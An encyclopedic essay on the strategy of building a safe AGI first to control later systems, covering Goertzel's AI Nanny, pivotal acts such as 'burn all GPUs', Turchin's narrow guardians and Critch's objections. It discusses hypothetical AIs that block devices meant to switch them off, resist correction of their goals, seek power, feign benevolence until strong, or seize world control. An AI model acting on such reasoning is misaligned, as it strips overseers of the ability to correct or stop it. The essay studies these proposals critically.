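# Building a safe AGI first and using it to control later AI systems

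## The strategy and the argument for it

Building a safe artificial general intelligence first and using it to control later AI systems is one proposed response to the risk that advanced AI could escape human control and cause a global catastrophe. A careful developer would be the first to build a powerful AI system that does what people intend. The developer, or a government behind it, would then use the system to stop others from building dangerous AI, or to protect the world from whatever they built. Versions of the idea date back to at least 2001.

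The strategy responds to a gap in ordinary safety work, most of which concerns how to give a single system good goals, test it, and confine it. Even if a laboratory makes its own system harmless, nobody is any safer from the system that another laboratory finishes a year later. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) call a method that fixes a single AI a local solution, and a method that ensures no AI on Earth is dangerous a global one. They argue that a local solution can become global if something spreads it to everyone else. An international agreement might do that, or the first AI might do it if it became the only global power.

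Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, argues that if each AI project carries some risk of existential catastrophe, the chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk. If n projects each carry an independent risk p, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a risk of 5% per project, that chance drops below one half with the fourteenth project, and at 2.5% it does so with the twenty-eighth. Extra care slows the decline, but the chance of survival still approaches zero as the number of projects grows.

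The cumulative risk would stay bounded if the risk fell quickly enough from each project to the next. For example, if the first project carried a 5% risk and each later project carried half the risk of the one before, the chance of survival would never fall below 90%. Good safety methods could have this effect if every developer adopted them. However, Dewey warned that many projects might be unable or unwilling to make the investment needed for robust control of their systems.

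### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, at or above human level. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A system is aligned if it reliably does what its developers or overseers intend, including when they cannot check. The case where they cannot check matters because an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, as Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues pointed out in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010). The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy, including a thief, can run the model.

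Under this strategy, a careful project builds an aligned AGI, the first system, before anyone else does and uses it to control later systems. Later systems are AI systems of similar or greater ability that anyone builds afterwards. The leading project is the developer closest to AGI, a rival project is any other developer that could reach AGI soon after it, and the lead is how far ahead the leading project is, in time, of its nearest rival.

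Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes a fast takeoff, in which AI gets better at improving AI, so that capabilities that used to double every year double every month, then every week, then every day. Some writers use the word for the start of this process. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses it to mean the full automation of AI research. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), his median date for that was the end of 2028.

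### Where the idea came from

The earliest full statement of the strategy came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) defined "Friendly AI" as the production of actions that benefit people and do not harm them, in any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Because this definition covered systems far beyond the human level, Yudkowsky ruled out safety methods that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, which would fail in the long term. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force. For both reasons, safety had to lie in the AI's own goals.

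Alex_Altair's wiki summary of the book, *Creating Friendly AI*, gives two of the book's reasons for hurrying. The first is that a Friendly AI would help with every later problem. The second is that as computers improve, unsafe AI gets easier to build relative to safe AI, because with enough computing power programmers can build AI by brute force without much understanding, whereas Friendliness depends on understanding. A careful project that waits therefore falls behind.

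By 2010 the institute had added a political reason and a technical one. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce because AI offered such large benefits and such an advantage to whoever had it. They also thought the jump to superintelligence might be sudden. They saw software as the bottleneck, so by the time someone wrote the right program, there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. The first AI with humanlike research ability might then improve faster than researchers and policymakers could develop safety measures. The software-bottleneck view now looks weak, given how much computing power went into the systems of the 2020s, but the worry about AI speeding up AI research still looks reasonable.

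In October 2013, safety researchers debated whether they could simply give their results to whichever project was closest to building AGI, instead of building it first themselves. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of the discussion. Yudkowsky saw no sign that civilization was dealing with the problem and summed up the mission as "just go do it". He had little hope of using theorems to make someone else's nearly finished AGI safe, because he thought safety had to be part of the design from the start. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, thought that the more technical safety work people do in advance, the later in a project they can add safety measures. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, doubted that an AI with opaque, statistically trained perception inside it would necessarily be dangerous. If safety can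 be added late, being first matters much less, and the money might do more good spent on methods that any developer could use.

People disagree about whether MIRI meant to build the system itself. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai, a longtime critic of the plan, says it did, but some respondents objected to that description. Yudkowsky's position in the 2013 transcript seems to fall in between. He said that the work need not happen in "MIRI's basement", but that it would take a project with far more concern for safety than any that existed then. The aim also narrowed over the years. Dai and several respondents describe a move from a "sovereign" AI, which would act on its own judgement across the world, to a "task" AI, which would do one specific job. One respondent tentatively dates the change to around 2016.

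Such a system might bring about what Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, called a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligence that no other entity was able to threaten. The agency need not run daily life. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise go almost unnoticed.

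All singletons can solve global coordination problems, including dangerous arms races, which makes the concept useful here. Bostrom also described how an agency that gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI could become a singleton by using its superiority to keep others from catching up. The danger is that a bad singleton ruins a whole civilization rather than just one state. Rivals cannot overtake it, its people cannot emigrate, and nobody has a better example to copy. Bostrom (1998) had already told a mailing list that the hypothesis of a coming singleton does not specify what purposes the singleton would efficiently serve.

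Dewey looked for every way of ending the period of risk and found four that could plausibly work:

- **International coordination**, in which governments jointly control the technology.
- **A sovereign AI**, a superintelligence that acts independently on a global scale.
- **An AI-empowered project**, in which people hold the power and AI gives it to them.
- **Some other decisive technological advantage**, which comes from a technology other than AI.

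The strategy has two pure forms, the sovereign AI and the AI-empowered project, which differ in who is in charge at the end. Turchin and colleagues also report Dewey's distinction between proactive systems, which prevent the creation of other AIs, and reactive ones, which let them appear and limit the danger they pose. In slides from the year before, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, Dewey (2014) judged that planning and carrying out a complete solution was probably too hard for lack of information, and recommended gradual work on safety knowledge and coordination.

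Turchin and colleagues sorted the global solutions by how many AI systems exist in the end. With *no AI*, a ban or some other barrier keeps AGI from appearing. With *one AI*, the first superintelligence prevents the creation of any others. With *many AIs*, a network of systems polices itself. With *humans inside AI*, people merge with the technology or form part of it. The strategy belongs mostly under "one AI", though a safe system that helps many others keep watch partly fits "many AIs". Turchin and colleagues did not favour the pure version, because they thought a controllable self-improving AI was probably out of reach for a couple of decades, with safety theory lagging behind AI development. They preferred collections of narrower AI tools and safety sold as a service.

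### The argument in six premises

The case for the strategy rests on six claims.

1. Someone will build dangerous AI unless something prevents it.
2. A careful project can get there first.
3. That project can make its system safe, and know that it is safe, within its lead.
4. The system can restrain later systems or withstand them.
5. It can do so before a rival, stolen or escaped system becomes dangerous.
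6. Those who command the system will use it for this purpose, and rivals will not stop them first.

Take any one away and the conclusion no longer follows.

The strategy is needed only if premise 1 is true. If every capable developer stopped, or every developer learned to build safely, it would be reckless to create a system with power over all the others. The AI Futures Project now proposes something close to a stop. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 but concedes that people cannot prevent it forever. So the group accepts a long-run version of premise 1 but rejects the conclusion that somebody must win a race.

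Premise 2 needs the word "careful" because whatever power lets a safe first system control its successors would let an unsafe one do the same, and safety work takes time that a careless competitor can use to move faster. Turchin and colleagues find some encouragement in the history of the atomic bomb, which suggests to them that the first concerted effort at AGI may also attract the most careful people. Scientists on the Manhattan Project studied whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, while later programmes were sloppier, and the Soviets exploded a bomb over their own troops. This is a thin basis for a generalization. Being first also did not enable the United States to stop others from building the bomb. It had the bomb in 1945, proposed international control in 1946, and still faced a Soviet bomb in 1949.

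Premise 3 requires a project to build a safe system and to have good grounds for believing it is safe. Dai argues that MIRI's old plan failed the second requirement, because a small team could never have become confident enough to justify launching, even if alignment was in fact easy. On this argument, a cautious team would never have launched, which made the plan pointless, and launching anyway would have been reckless. The leading project also has a deadline for gaining this confidence, because its spare time, which Turchin and colleagues call its "safety time gap", runs out once a rival catches up.

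The argument needs premise 4 because a safe system could satisfy the first three premises without doing anything about later AI systems. Also, if developers keep the first system safe by limiting what it can do, later systems without those limits may become more capable than it.

Premise 5 is about timing. The first system must be able to restrain each rival before that rival becomes dangerous. Rivals don't need to do their own research. Someone who steals the first system's weights immediately has an equally capable system that the original overseers don't control, and a copy that escapes has no overseers.

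Premise 6 is about the people in control. A company or government in command of the most powerful system in the world could use it for other purposes, or hesitate and never use it. Its rivals could also interfere. Turchin and colleagues note that using an AI in one country to suppress AI in another could count as an act of war. Deliberately creating an AI for that purpose might provoke a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and the mere intention to create one might attract foreign and domestic secret services. Dai blames talk of the plan for inspiring competitors such as DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race. According to a reply to Dai, loud public warnings about superintelligence are a more likely cause than MIRI's own plan to build it.

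Each of the argument's six premises can be likely even if all six together are unlikely to hold. Suppose premise 1 has an 80% chance of being true, and each later premise has an 80% chance given that all the earlier ones hold. The chance that all six hold is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. For that chance to reach 50%, each premise would need a chance of about 89%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

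The 26% is the chance that the whole argument holds, not humanity's chance of survival. If premise 1 is false, the danger never arrives and the strategy is unnecessary. If premise 1 is true, the chance that the other five all hold is about 33% in this example. Each figure has to be conditional on the ones before it because the premises are related. For instance, a long lead helps with both premises 3 and 5, so multiplying six separate pessimistic estimates would count the same worry several times.

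A low overall probability of success is not enough to reject the strategy either. Someone replying to Dai recalled that the strategy used to be pitched as a very bad plan, but better than every other plan. A critic who accepts premise 1 therefore has to name an alternative and multiply the probabilities of its premises in the same way. A worldwide slowdown, for example, requires that governments agree to it, that they can detect cheating, and that the agreement lasts until somebody knows how to build the technology safely.

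Premise 4 leaves open what it means to "restrain or withstand" later systems, and proposals take three forms. A standing guardian, such as the "AI Nanny" proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, continuously monitors the world and stops dangerous AI wherever it appears. A single intervention, or "pivotal act", uses AI once to end the danger of others building unaligned AGI. Defensive deployment lets other developers keep building AI and uses safe AI to find, block or withstand the harm their systems could do.

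## A standing guardian with worldwide powers

The best-known design for a standing guardian is the AI Nanny, which Goertzel (2011) described in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* He expected AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology to let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and doubted that government agencies could keep up. He also thought nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would stay friendly while it rewrote itself. So he proposed a mildly superhuman AI that would temporarily keep dangerous technology in check while people worked out how to bring about a good Singularity, the point at which AI far beyond human intelligence transforms the world. Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

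### Powers and goals

In this sketch, the Nanny stands roughly as far above humans as humans stand above apes. It has access to surveillance systems worldwide, both online and in the physical world. It controls a huge number of robots and has connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of buildings. It takes whichever actions it calculates will best serve an explicit set of goals, which its builders program in advance:

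1. Avoid changing these goals.
2. Avoid raising its own general intelligence quickly.
3. Cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
4. Help to end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers.
5. Block any new technology that could stop it from achieving the rest of its goals.
6. Avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
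7. Stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals.

The ban on changing its goals stops the guardian from drifting towards purposes of its own, but it also locks in any mistake its builders made. The duty to be open-minded is meant to reduce that risk. Goertzel also accepted that the limit on self-improvement would keep the guardian from making itself dramatically smarter, even if it met a problem that called for it.

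The duty to block technology makes the system a guardian. This duty is defined by threats to the guardian's goals rather than threats to people. An engineered plague would count because the guardian has to fight disease and death, but so would a device for switching the guardian off.

The guardian has to apply the bar on unpopular actions without a vote, by predicting what people would say if they knew its plans. Suppose that 80% of people love a new AI system that the guardian knows to be dangerous. They would oppose its removal, so the guardian would have to leave the system alone under one goal and remove it under another. Goertzel gave no rule for such conflicts. People might change their minds if they also knew the guardian's reasons, but then the guardian would be acting on its own idea of what better-informed people would want. A wiki entry on the proposal, *Nanny AI*, does refer to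 humanity's "extrapolated desires", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Those are much harder to work out than a majority opinion.

### The case for building it

Goertzel's argument has five premises, of which the first four are empirical and the fifth is normative:

1. Halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable.
2. As technology advances, people can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
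3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and head off disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would very probably launch a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long block on new technologies is undesirable.

He thought that recent trends strongly supported the first three premises and that the fourth was common sense, though he called none of them certain. Goertzel's follow-up paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), replied to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had suggested that if no Singularity came in the next few centuries, the most likely reason would be that people or AIs had chosen not to pursue one. Goertzel offered the Nanny as a plausible way this could happen, and acknowledged that its builders might design it to prevent a Singularity permanently. The fifth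 premise rules out the permanent version, but someone who feared superintelligence more than stagnation could reject that premise.

The premise about monitoring is open to doubt, at least for AI. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reports that several writers think a country could hide AGI research much more easily than a nuclear weapons programme. But it adds that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which less elaborate surveillance might detect. The enormous data centres of the 2020s support that point for now. If ordinary inspectors can find the dangerous projects, the world may not need a superhuman inspector. The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which also drew the most serious objection, discussed below after the others.

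### Objections and replies

Goertzel granted that a Nanny would need a world government, or something close to one. Either one party would install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they did in 2011. He hoped they would do so once their leaders saw the danger. Sotala and Yampolskiy were less hopeful, because a single country that stays out could cause a catastrophe, and nations have found it very hard to cooperate on nuclear disarmament and climate change. They also cite work by Goertzel suggesting that after a "Sputnik" moment for AGI, full AGI might arrive before a treaty could. In that case, one party would have to install the Nanny alone to be fast enough, and its rivals would struggle to tell this apart from a bid to rule the world.

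Those rivals might also suspect that the builders had added a secret override. Goertzel argued that anyone who suspected this would probably capture and torture the developers to get the password, so the developers would have good reason not to add an override. This threat would deter them only until the Nanny was running, because the Nanny could then protect them. His other suggestion, an open, international and democratic project, is better but needs cooperation that may not be available.

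The guardian might also misinterpret its goals. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an essay that disputes such scenarios, describes one in which a Nanny AI that wants to make people happy connects everyone's brain to a dopamine drip. Goertzel's own list of goals has similar gaps. A guardian told to end involuntary death could persuade people to die willingly, and one forbidden to act against a strong majority could change the majority's mind. Goertzel called this a tough problem with no perfect solution. The duty to be open-minded helps, but he admitted that the guardian might misinterpret that too. He also imagined someone finding a fatal flaw just after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake, and offered no remedy.

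Goertzel responded to the worry that somebody might secretly build an AI smarter than the Nanny by asking readers to picture a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison is weaker if the people under supervision have AI systems nearly as good as the guardian, rather than only their own brains. A reader commenting on the essay predicted that several competing AGIs would emerge at around the same time. The guardian may improve itself only slowly, so it would have to stop its rivals early, before they overtook it.

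Another fear is that the guardian would seek power for itself. Goertzel answered that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to become greedy. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had argued that advanced AIs of almost any kind would try to gain resources and protect themselves. Goertzel thought this applied only to AIs competing with rough equals, and the Nanny would have none.

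Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, disagreed in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012). In his view, the argument never depended on competition. Intelligent systems make plans, and certain things, such as resources, help with nearly any plan. If programmers hard-wired rules against pursuing these things, a superhuman AI would realize that it could achieve more without the rules and look for a way around them. Goertzel replied that the AIs people build will not necessarily pursue such things, even if they help with many goals. He had already objected that a similar argument by Bostrom seemed to assume AIs that arise through something like natural selection, rather than carefully engineered ones.

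Muehlhauser's point about rules is weaker against the Nanny than it looks, because the Nanny's restraints are among its goals. Muehlhauser expected intelligent systems to preserve their final goals. By that reasoning, the Nanny would try to keep its restraints, but it would try just as hard to keep badly written goals and would resist anyone who tried to correct them. It has little need to seek power, because its builders give it control of the world at the start and tell it to block whatever threatens its work. The greater worry is that it might never give up that power.

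### Is a Nanny any easier than a Friendly AI?

Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon disputed the premise that a Nanny would be easier to build than a Friendly AI. *Nanny AI* reports that they suggested in a book chapter that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI. If so, building a Nanny first would gain very little time, because anyone who could do it safely would already be close to being able to build the system it was supposed to wait for.

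The first part of the argument is about self-improvement. A guardian able to police the whole world would have to be very capable, and Muehlhauser expected very capable AIs to try to improve themselves so they could better achieve their goals. The guardian's goals would therefore have to survive radical changes to its design, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

A guardian that acts everywhere, and that nobody can overrule, needs goals that reflect a good grasp of what people care about. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Muehlhauser's warning that moral philosophy has no satisfactory formal account of human values, and that every moral theory so far would have bad consequences if a superintelligent machine carried it out. For instance, a machine told to satisfy as many preferences as possible might alter people's brains to make their preferences easy to satisfy.

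Goertzel answered the first part in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). He thought people could probably build an AI well above the human level without designing it for radical self-modification. He complained that Muehlhauser and Salamon had asserted the opposite without giving reasons. Muehlhauser pointed to Omohundro's arguments, but agreed that the Nanny deserved several papers of its own.

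Goertzel's answer is partly convincing, because it is easier to build a system that stays roughly as it is than one whose goals must survive endless rewriting. But he had no comparable answer to the problem of content. Four of his seven goals (the ones about disease and death, dangerous technology, majority opinion and open-mindedness) depend on the guardian understanding what people mean and want. It could perhaps manage with a rougher understanding than a permanent ruler would need, because it would only be preserving the world for its successor, but two centuries is a long time to live under a guardian that only roughly understands people. "Most of the problems" therefore seems about right, and "all" seems too strong.

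Goertzel said that turning an AGI into a Nanny should not be too hard if the AGI had explicit, programmed goals, as in his own OpenCog project, and he expected the first AGI to be of that type. He conceded that it might be much harder with an AGI that closely copied the human brain, if its designers had only a weak understanding of its inner workings. That concession matters more now because the leading systems of 2026, though they do not copy the brain in detail, are huge trained neural networks. Their developers understand them only partly and cannot program the Nanny's seven goals into them directly.

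### Making the guardian weaker

Alexey Turchin, who co-wrote the survey of global solutions, accepted this objection but wanted to keep the guardian. He reasoned that a Nanny as far above people as people are above apes is already a superintelligence and brings all the usual problems of control. His *Narrow AI Nanny* therefore proposes a weaker guardian built from narrow AI, which outperforms people only at particular tasks, such as breaking codes or finding patterns in surveillance data. People would supply the general intelligence. These "AI Police" would do what intelligence agencies do now, but without gaps in their surveillance, and would have monitoring tools in every research centre capable of building dangerous AI.

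Surveillance alone would not give them authority over other countries. Turchin's plan therefore starts with a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate the world. It has four steps:

1. Gain a decisive advantage and know that one has it.
2. Use it to take over the world.
3. Set up the AI Police.
4. Ban advanced AI research, or let it advance slowly along some safe path.

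Turchin thinks the secret service of a nuclear superpower is the body most likely to do this, perhaps by using narrow AI to locate all of an enemy's nuclear weapons and get the codes to disable them. It would have to act quickly, because its advantage might last no more than a year. It would also have to be sure of its superiority, which is difficult when rivals bluff. In 1947, for example, the Soviet Union vaguely claimed that the nuclear secret was no longer a secret. Turchin thinks an advantage in intelligence-gathering is the easiest kind to be sure of. The Allies could tell that they were ahead in codebreaking during the Second World War, because the Axis powers would have switched to harder codes if they'd had similar machines.

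Turchin does not recommend the plan, and calls it potentially dangerous and immoral. A country that overestimated its advantage could start a world war. A country that succeeded might become a corrupt global dictatorship, and would probably have acted for nationalistic reasons, with little interest in AI safety. Overcentralized surveillance also tends to miss what happens at its own centre, where the most powerful AI would be. The proposal makes the AI easier to control, but most of the danger then comes from the people who command it.

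Turchin also proposes using an upload, a computer simulation of a particular human brain, as the guardian. In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, a working draft, Turchin argues that an upload would have human values, understand instructions in context, and fail in familiar ways. Supervisors could read its thoughts as inner speech. It would also struggle to improve itself, because its code would take up about 10¹⁵ bytes of messy detail while its working memory stayed the size of a human's. Turchin estimates that running it a thousand times faster would raise its performance by only roughly log(1000), which is 3 in base 10 and about 7 with natural logarithms.

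The candidate would train for years in science and moral philosophy, and would have to welcome being copied. Doctors would then end the person's biological life and scan the brain. Turchin knows of nobody suitable, and warns that someone who looks ideal may be a psychopath. He also lists many ways an upload could go wrong, such as rebelling, becoming hungry for power, falling mentally ill or feeling like a prisoner. He proposes a scaffold of narrow AI around the upload to record its thoughts, regulate its emotions, reward useful behaviour and detect mental illness. But he also says small tweaks could completely unbalance an upload, and this would include regulating its emotions. Greater intervention by the scaffold would also make the guardian less like the person whose values made it seem safe.

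Uploading technology is also far behind. Turchin notes that researchers had spent 30 years failing to simulate the nervous system of a nematode worm. A simplified model of the human mind would be quicker to build, but he points out that if it were too simple and effective, it would be the type of general AI that the guardian is meant to prevent. Turchin has since experimented with "sideloads", in which a language model imitates a particular person from a very long written description. He distinguishes these from uploads. A sideload runs on an ordinary language model, so people would have to trust that model too.

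### Is a safe guardian strong enough?

Police forces routinely catch people who are smarter than any of their officers, because the police have more staff, information and legal power. A guardian of modest intelligence could have the same advantages. It would mostly need to find and shut down large computing projects, which narrow AI or a team of uploads might be able to do.

The trouble starts if it misses one. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that AGIs would eventually wield great power even after a slow takeoff, so people could not leave enforcement "to just humans or narrow AIs". They were discussing policing AGIs that already exist, which is harder than preventing people from building them. Turchin's guardians are only suited to prevention. They would have to be in place before anyone had AGI, and he relied on narrow AI continuing to advance while AGI lagged behind. Since then, the most capable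 systems have been general-purpose ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy also cite the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that uploads would arrive after AGI and be weaker than AIs designed for computers from the start.

A guardian that can only prevent also needs an extremely low failure rate. Suppose somebody makes one serious attempt to build a forbidden AI each year, and the guardian stops 99% of attempts. The chance that it stops every attempt for 200 years is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. It would have to stop about 99.65% of attempts to have an even chance. These numbers are invented, and fear of getting caught would discourage some people from trying. But AGI would probably get cheaper to build, so the guardian would have to look for smaller and smaller projects. A weak guardian therefore looks better suited to preventing AGI for a decade or two than for Goertzel's two centuries.

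### Handing over control

When asked what would happen after the 200 years, Goertzel wrote that he had no idea, "and that's the whole point". He expected people to understand much better by then what was possible. If they still could not reliably launch a good Singularity, they could restart the Nanny for another couple of hundred years, or give it a more sophisticated condition for ceding control.

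In the best case, the Nanny has worked well and researchers have designed a successor, which must be more intelligent than the Nanny. The Nanny must then decide whether the successor is safe. People cannot check the decision, because the Nanny is as far beyond them as they are beyond apes, and the successor is further still. The Nanny isn't well placed to judge either. Goertzel preferred a Nanny to a Friendly AI partly because of the "almost surely irreducible uncertainty" in creating something massively more intelligent than oneself, and the Nanny would face the same uncertainty in year 200.

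His rule makes things worse because it sets a date but no standard of safety. Read literally, it requires the Nanny to hand over control on time even if the only candidate is dangerous, and the ban on changing its goals prevents it from extending the deadline. If the builders instead let the Nanny cede control only to a successor it judged safe, a Nanny with slightly wrong goals, or one that was merely very cautious, could reject every candidate for ever. People would then have the permanent guardian that Goertzel rejects in his fifth premise, without having chosen it, and would have no way to tell whether its refusals were wise.

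The 200 years of research might help less than he hoped. Part of the Nanny's purpose is to prevent experiments with AI smarter than itself, so researchers would have plenty of theory and few tests. Handing power to the successor gradually would provide some evidence of its safety, but a deceptive successor could behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. A mathematical proof of safety that people could check with simple tools would be better. It would first require a mathematical definition of "safe", which brings back the problem of specifying human values.

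A weaker guardian, such as an upload, would not remove the difficulty. People could follow its reasoning because it would be no cleverer than they are, but for the same reason it would be no better than they are at judging a superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that people cannot always delegate the great challenges of advanced AI to future AI systems. Choosing the guardian's successor looks like one they cannot delegate, because they would have to trust the guardian's judgement when they could no longer correct a mistake.

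## A single intervention that stops other projects

A standing guardian has to stay trustworthy for as long as the danger lasts. With a pivotal act, people would have to trust the AI for a much shorter time, because its operators could switch it off after a single intervention.

### What counts as pivotal

*Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site that hosted much of Yudkowsky's writing, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, researchers use it for events that decide the outcome in humanity's favour or make that far more likely. The definition is deliberately strict because people seeking grants can argue that almost any project helps a little.

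One of the entry's examples is an AI confined so tightly that it can only report whether certain theorems, chosen in advance, have proofs. It might advance mathematics, and mathematics might help with alignment, but every developer could still build AGI as before, so the AI's work would not be pivotal. Another example is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that each does about 190 years of work a week. They would still have to solve alignment, but they would be working much faster than everyone else. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, someone who took part in MIRI's discussions recalls suggesting that AI be used to make billions of dollars, and being told that a pivotal act had to be much bigger than that.

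A reader commenting on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022) wanted to drop the term “pivotal act” because it nudges people towards heroic actions, and complex systems are mostly made safer in other ways.

MIRI (2017) thought people would need a stable period to work out what a good long-run future looks like before they could choose one. Such an act would have to come first and end the acute risk from AGI, most likely by using AGI to automate a small set of science and engineering tasks. The AI's job would end when the stable period began, and people would make the lasting decisions. MIRI thought the project would need strong security, trustworthy command and enough of a lead to spend time on safety. It did not believe any existing project met all of its conditions.

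### Burning the chips

Yudkowsky's stock example is "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which developers train most AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagines an AGI releasing nanomachines, or molecule-scale robots, to hunt down the chips. He does not recommend this, because nanomachines that have to work safely all over the planet would be needlessly hard to align. He thinks every known pivotal act is too shocking for respectable discussion, so he picked one he could honestly say he did not advocate. He uses it to show scale, calling it a mild overestimate of the power an AI would need to stop somebody else from destroying the world six months or three years later.

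It would be hard to make the effect last. Ordinary processors can do much of the same work as GPUs, and chip designers could study how the nanomachines identify their targets and design chips they would miss. Destroying every chip once would delay other projects only until more chips were made. In one discussion, Yudkowsky therefore said the nanomachines would also have to prevent anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU, so that AGI development stayed suspended until somebody chose to unlock it.

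Otto Barten, who runs the Existential Risk Observatory, which warns the public about AI, argues in *We should think about the pivotal act again* (2025) that this commits the AI to much more than destroying chips. He thinks people who were forbidden to make GPUs without knowing why would rise up, so the AI would have to suppress humanity for ever. "For ever" seems too strong if the ban is temporary and people come to accept the reasons for it. Still, if somebody has to enforce the ban for decades, the plan is close to having a standing guardian with a narrower job.

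### Why a weak AI would not be enough

The reasoning in *AGI Ruin* goes as follows:

1. Dangerous AI keeps getting easier to build. Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others can too. If the powerful developers all hold back, they only postpone this, unless progress in both hardware and software halts across the whole Earth.
2. A system that is harmless because it is weak does nothing about the other developers. A sponge is harmless too.
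3. Somebody must therefore use an AGI to stop the others while only one or a few developers have one.
4. Stopping them takes abilities that people don't have. The other developers don't want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as whoever is trying to stop them.
5. An AI with those abilities is not safe by virtue of being weak.
6. The builders must therefore align a system that could kill everyone.

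The developers would also have to succeed without much practice. Developers usually train an AI by letting it fail many times, but they couldn't do this for an act like burning all GPUs, because other people would notice the failed attempts. The AI would therefore have to behave well in a situation very unlike its training. Yudkowsky would accept a pivotal AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks developers are not on course to achieve even that.

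The claim that no weak act exists rests on a dilemma. If people could already stop every dangerous project, they would not need AI to do it. If they can't, they need a system that can do things they couldn't work out themselves, and they have no reason to assume that it is harmless. But people may lack time, staff or political agreement rather than ideas. A thousand supervised copies of an AI no cleverer than a good engineer could finish work that no human team could, without having any ideas their supervisors couldn't follow. Premise 4 partly answers this objection, since rivals might soon have a thousand copies of their own. Yudkowsky also points out that people have looked for a weak act and failed to find one. This is some evidence that none exists, but not proof, because the group that searched was fairly small.

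AI progress has since made "weak" harder to define. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find critical security holes in every operating system and browser, and could hypothetically have taken down the US power grid. So an AI well short of superintelligence can do damage on the scale of a state. This helps only a little in the search for a weak pivotal act, because knocking out data centres for a month would not stop people from rebuilding them, and nobody would consider an AI with that power weak enough to be safe.

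If no weak act will do, the best choice is the least capable system that can do the job. In *Minimality principle*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that the first AGI should carry out whichever plan requires the least dangerous thinking, even if another plan looks less drastic. For example, it might usually search for solutions within a single field. It would search across every field only rarely, with its operators' permission, and they would check the results before it continued. MIRI had to explain that the "minimal aligned AGI" in its plan meant one with minimal capabilities, not one that was only minimally safe.

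This principle can make the politics harder. Designing a machine that destroys chips might require less understanding of people than persuading every government to regulate chips, so it might be a safer task to give an AI. But it would alarm everyone else much more.

### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agrees that no weak act exists. But he argued in two 2022 posts that no single actor should try to turn the world onto a safer path, because one actor would need so much power to do it.

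The first post was about plans to shut down all other AGI projects by force. Critch counts as force any method that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. A project might hack into its competitors' systems and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, or flood the public with AI-written campaigns against them. It might also demonstrate one of these powers and threaten to use it.

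Critch expected much of the harm to come before anyone had an AGI to use. Employees change jobs and talk, so rivals would learn of the plan. They would fear for their property and even their lives, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong. In response, they would race harder and take more risks to build AGI first. The project would have to hire people willing to take a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions would not want to work with them. As the team grew, its members would start to suspect each other of abandoning the plan. If the project did build a powerful AI, the team would feel pressure to use it before competitors could interfere.

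Nobody has measured these predicted effects. The prediction about racing resembles Dai's claim, which others dispute, that MIRI's plan drew competitors into the field. Still, a company would have an obvious reason to fear a competitor that planned to destroy its computers.

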